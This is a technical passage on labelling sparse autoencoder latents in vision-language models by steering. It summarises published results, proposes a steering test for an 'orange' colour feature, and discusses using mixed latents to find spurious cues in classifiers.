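Steering can also generate the label. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave a vision-language model a white image and added one latent's direction to the vision encoder's activations at every position. They then asked the model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. The white image contains no objects that could suggest a label by association. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

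They tested the method on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, using SAEs with 8,192 latents, and compared the labels with ones that the same models wrote after seeing each latent's top five images. In one version, they hid the patches where the latent did not fire. In another, they left the whole image visible and marked the active patches with a heatmap. They also tested a hybrid method that steered the model while showing it the top images.

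Two of their measures are especially useful here. For IoU, a segmentation model marks the parts of an image that fit the label, and the score is the overlap with the patches on which the latent fires. For AUROC (another name for AUC), an image generator draws pictures from the label, and the score measures how well the latent's responses distinguish these pictures from random photographs. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder:

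| Source of the label | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a white image | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 |

Steering alone matched the masked images on IoU but was worse on AUROC. The hybrid had a better AUROC than either method alone, and the pattern was the same in InternVL3. In a control experiment on 1,000 latents, the latents' real directions had an AUROC of 0.691, and random directions of the same length had 0.439. The labels therefore depend on the particular direction, not just on the prompt or on disturbing the model. The IoU scores are less convincing, because random directions reached 0.149 and real ones only 0.204.

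Both measures test whether a label predicts what activates the latent. Steering shows how the latent's direction affects the output, so a steering label could describe that effect correctly and still score badly. Agreement between steering labels and labels from top images is therefore informative. Ferrando and colleagues found that labels from top images scored better on AUROC when they resembled the steering labels.

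Disagreements between the two methods are harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents for which the methods differed most on IoU. For 125 of these in Gemma 3, the steering label described a background while the heatmap label named an animal. For one latent, the label based on top images described a bird on a branch, while the steering label described a cluster of branches with berries. Masking the inactive patches reduced these cases to 23, so most of the animal labels probably came from animals that happened to be nearby. But IoU only measures where a latent fires. An Elsewhere latent would also fire on the background, but the animal is an essential part of its meaning.

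Another weakness of the method is that a model may describe something that isn't in the image even without steering. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described the white image as blank, but the largest described a bird in flight. The largest model also gave the best labels overall, so researchers who use it should check whether a label differs from what the model produces without steering.

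Ferrando and colleagues found that steering is particularly good at bringing out low-level features, including repeating patterns and surface textures. This makes it promising for labelling features that objects tend to obscure in top images, but they do not report separate scores for colour or texture, so it is unclear how accurate those labels are.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, took labels from generated pictures instead. They steered latents in the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion and used another model to label what changed in the pictures. The labels included "neon" and "blonde hair". Adding the label to the original prompt raised the prompt's CLIP similarity to the steered pictures from 0.216 to 0.228. But steering had lowered the pictures' similarity to the original prompt from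 0.264 to 0.216, which suggests that it also changed things the prompt described. These latents represent text, so the results are only indirect evidence about visual features.

### Published tests of colour

Two studies from 2026 test colour more directly, though neither isolates a single SAE latent for orange. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the Stroop task, in which the name of one colour appears in letters of another. Edits that changed only the colour direction succeeded 37 to 41% of the time, depending on the prompt's wording. The directions for the written words were about twice as long as those for the colours, and adding a colour edit to a word edit usually made almost no difference. The shortest colour direction ran from orange to brown, which makes sense because the two colours differ only in relative luminance.

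*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues that when an image conflicts with a language model's learned associations, models often encode the visible colour correctly but fail to use it in their answers. With the best configuration for each of three models, including LLaVA, steering groups of latents improved accuracy on 293 colour images by 1.4 to 3.8%, or about 4 to 11 images if these are percentage points. The result still illustrates why a label is not enough to show what a latent does, since a latent could represent orange accurately in a model that answers "yellow" because the picture shows a banana.

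### A steering test for an orange feature

The recolouring test establishes whether orange activates a latent. A steering test would have to establish whether the latent's direction makes the model treat an image as orange without changing the object. Researchers could ask a vision-language model separate questions about the colour and the object, and record the probabilities of words such as "orange", "red", "pumpkin" and "mug". The two main interpretations make different predictions:

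| Edit | If the latent means orange | If it means typically orange things |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it on a grey mug | "Orange" rises, "mug" stays high | "Pumpkin" or "carrot" rises, "mug" falls |
| Lower it on an orange mug | "Orange" falls, "mug" stays high | Little change |
| Lower it on an orange pumpkin | "Orange" falls, "pumpkin" falls slightly | "Pumpkin" falls sharply |
| Set it to zero on a blue car | No change | No change |

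A clearly visible mug is more informative than a white image because it makes the language model less likely to guess. Given only a field of orange, the model may answer "pumpkin" because the words "orange" and "pumpkin" often occur together, even if the latent represents only colour.

Researchers can use the blue car to check whether the latent is active on an image with no orange. If they add the reconstruction error back, setting the latent to zero can change the output only if the latent was active. In a separate test, they can raise the latent on the same image, which should make "orange" more likely without making "car" less likely.

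The test also needs controls (random directions of the same length and latents for other colours) and values of α from the range found in real photographs. A latent that passes might still cover only part of a hue circle, so a full test of hue would have to steer several directions together.

### When a mixed feature is good enough

A feature can be useful without having a single meaning. One common task is to find spurious cues, which are properties that help a classifier on its training data but have nothing to do with the correct answer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* applies latents to two standard examples. In the CelebA portraits, the classifier predicts a person's recorded gender, and the spurious cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, the cue is the background.

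Suppose a latent in a Waterbirds classifier responds to lakes, boats and wet sand. If suppressing it changes many predictions, researchers have a good reason to check whether the classifier relies on the background. The latent's mixed meaning hardly matters for that purpose, because all three things are part of the background.

A latent that mixes the cue with the correct evidence is more of a problem. Suppose a latent's direction is 0.8 times the direction for blond hair plus 0.6 times the direction for facial features that the classifier should use. If the latent has an activation of 1, suppressing it changes the classifier's score by

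0.8 × (weight on blond hair) + 0.6 × (weight on facial features)

The output of a classifier with a weight of 0 on hair and 1 on facial features would still change by 0.6. Researchers who rely on the latent could therefore suspect that the classifier uses hair colour when it doesn't. They could check by recolouring the hair in the photographs without changing the face.

The same latent would be a poor way to remove the cue from a classifier that does use it, because suppressing the latent would also remove useful evidence from the face. Suppressing a mixed latent is also not enough to show that a model ignores a property. If suppressing an orange latent has no effect, the model may still be using orange through other latents, especially if the SAE has split the colour among several of them.
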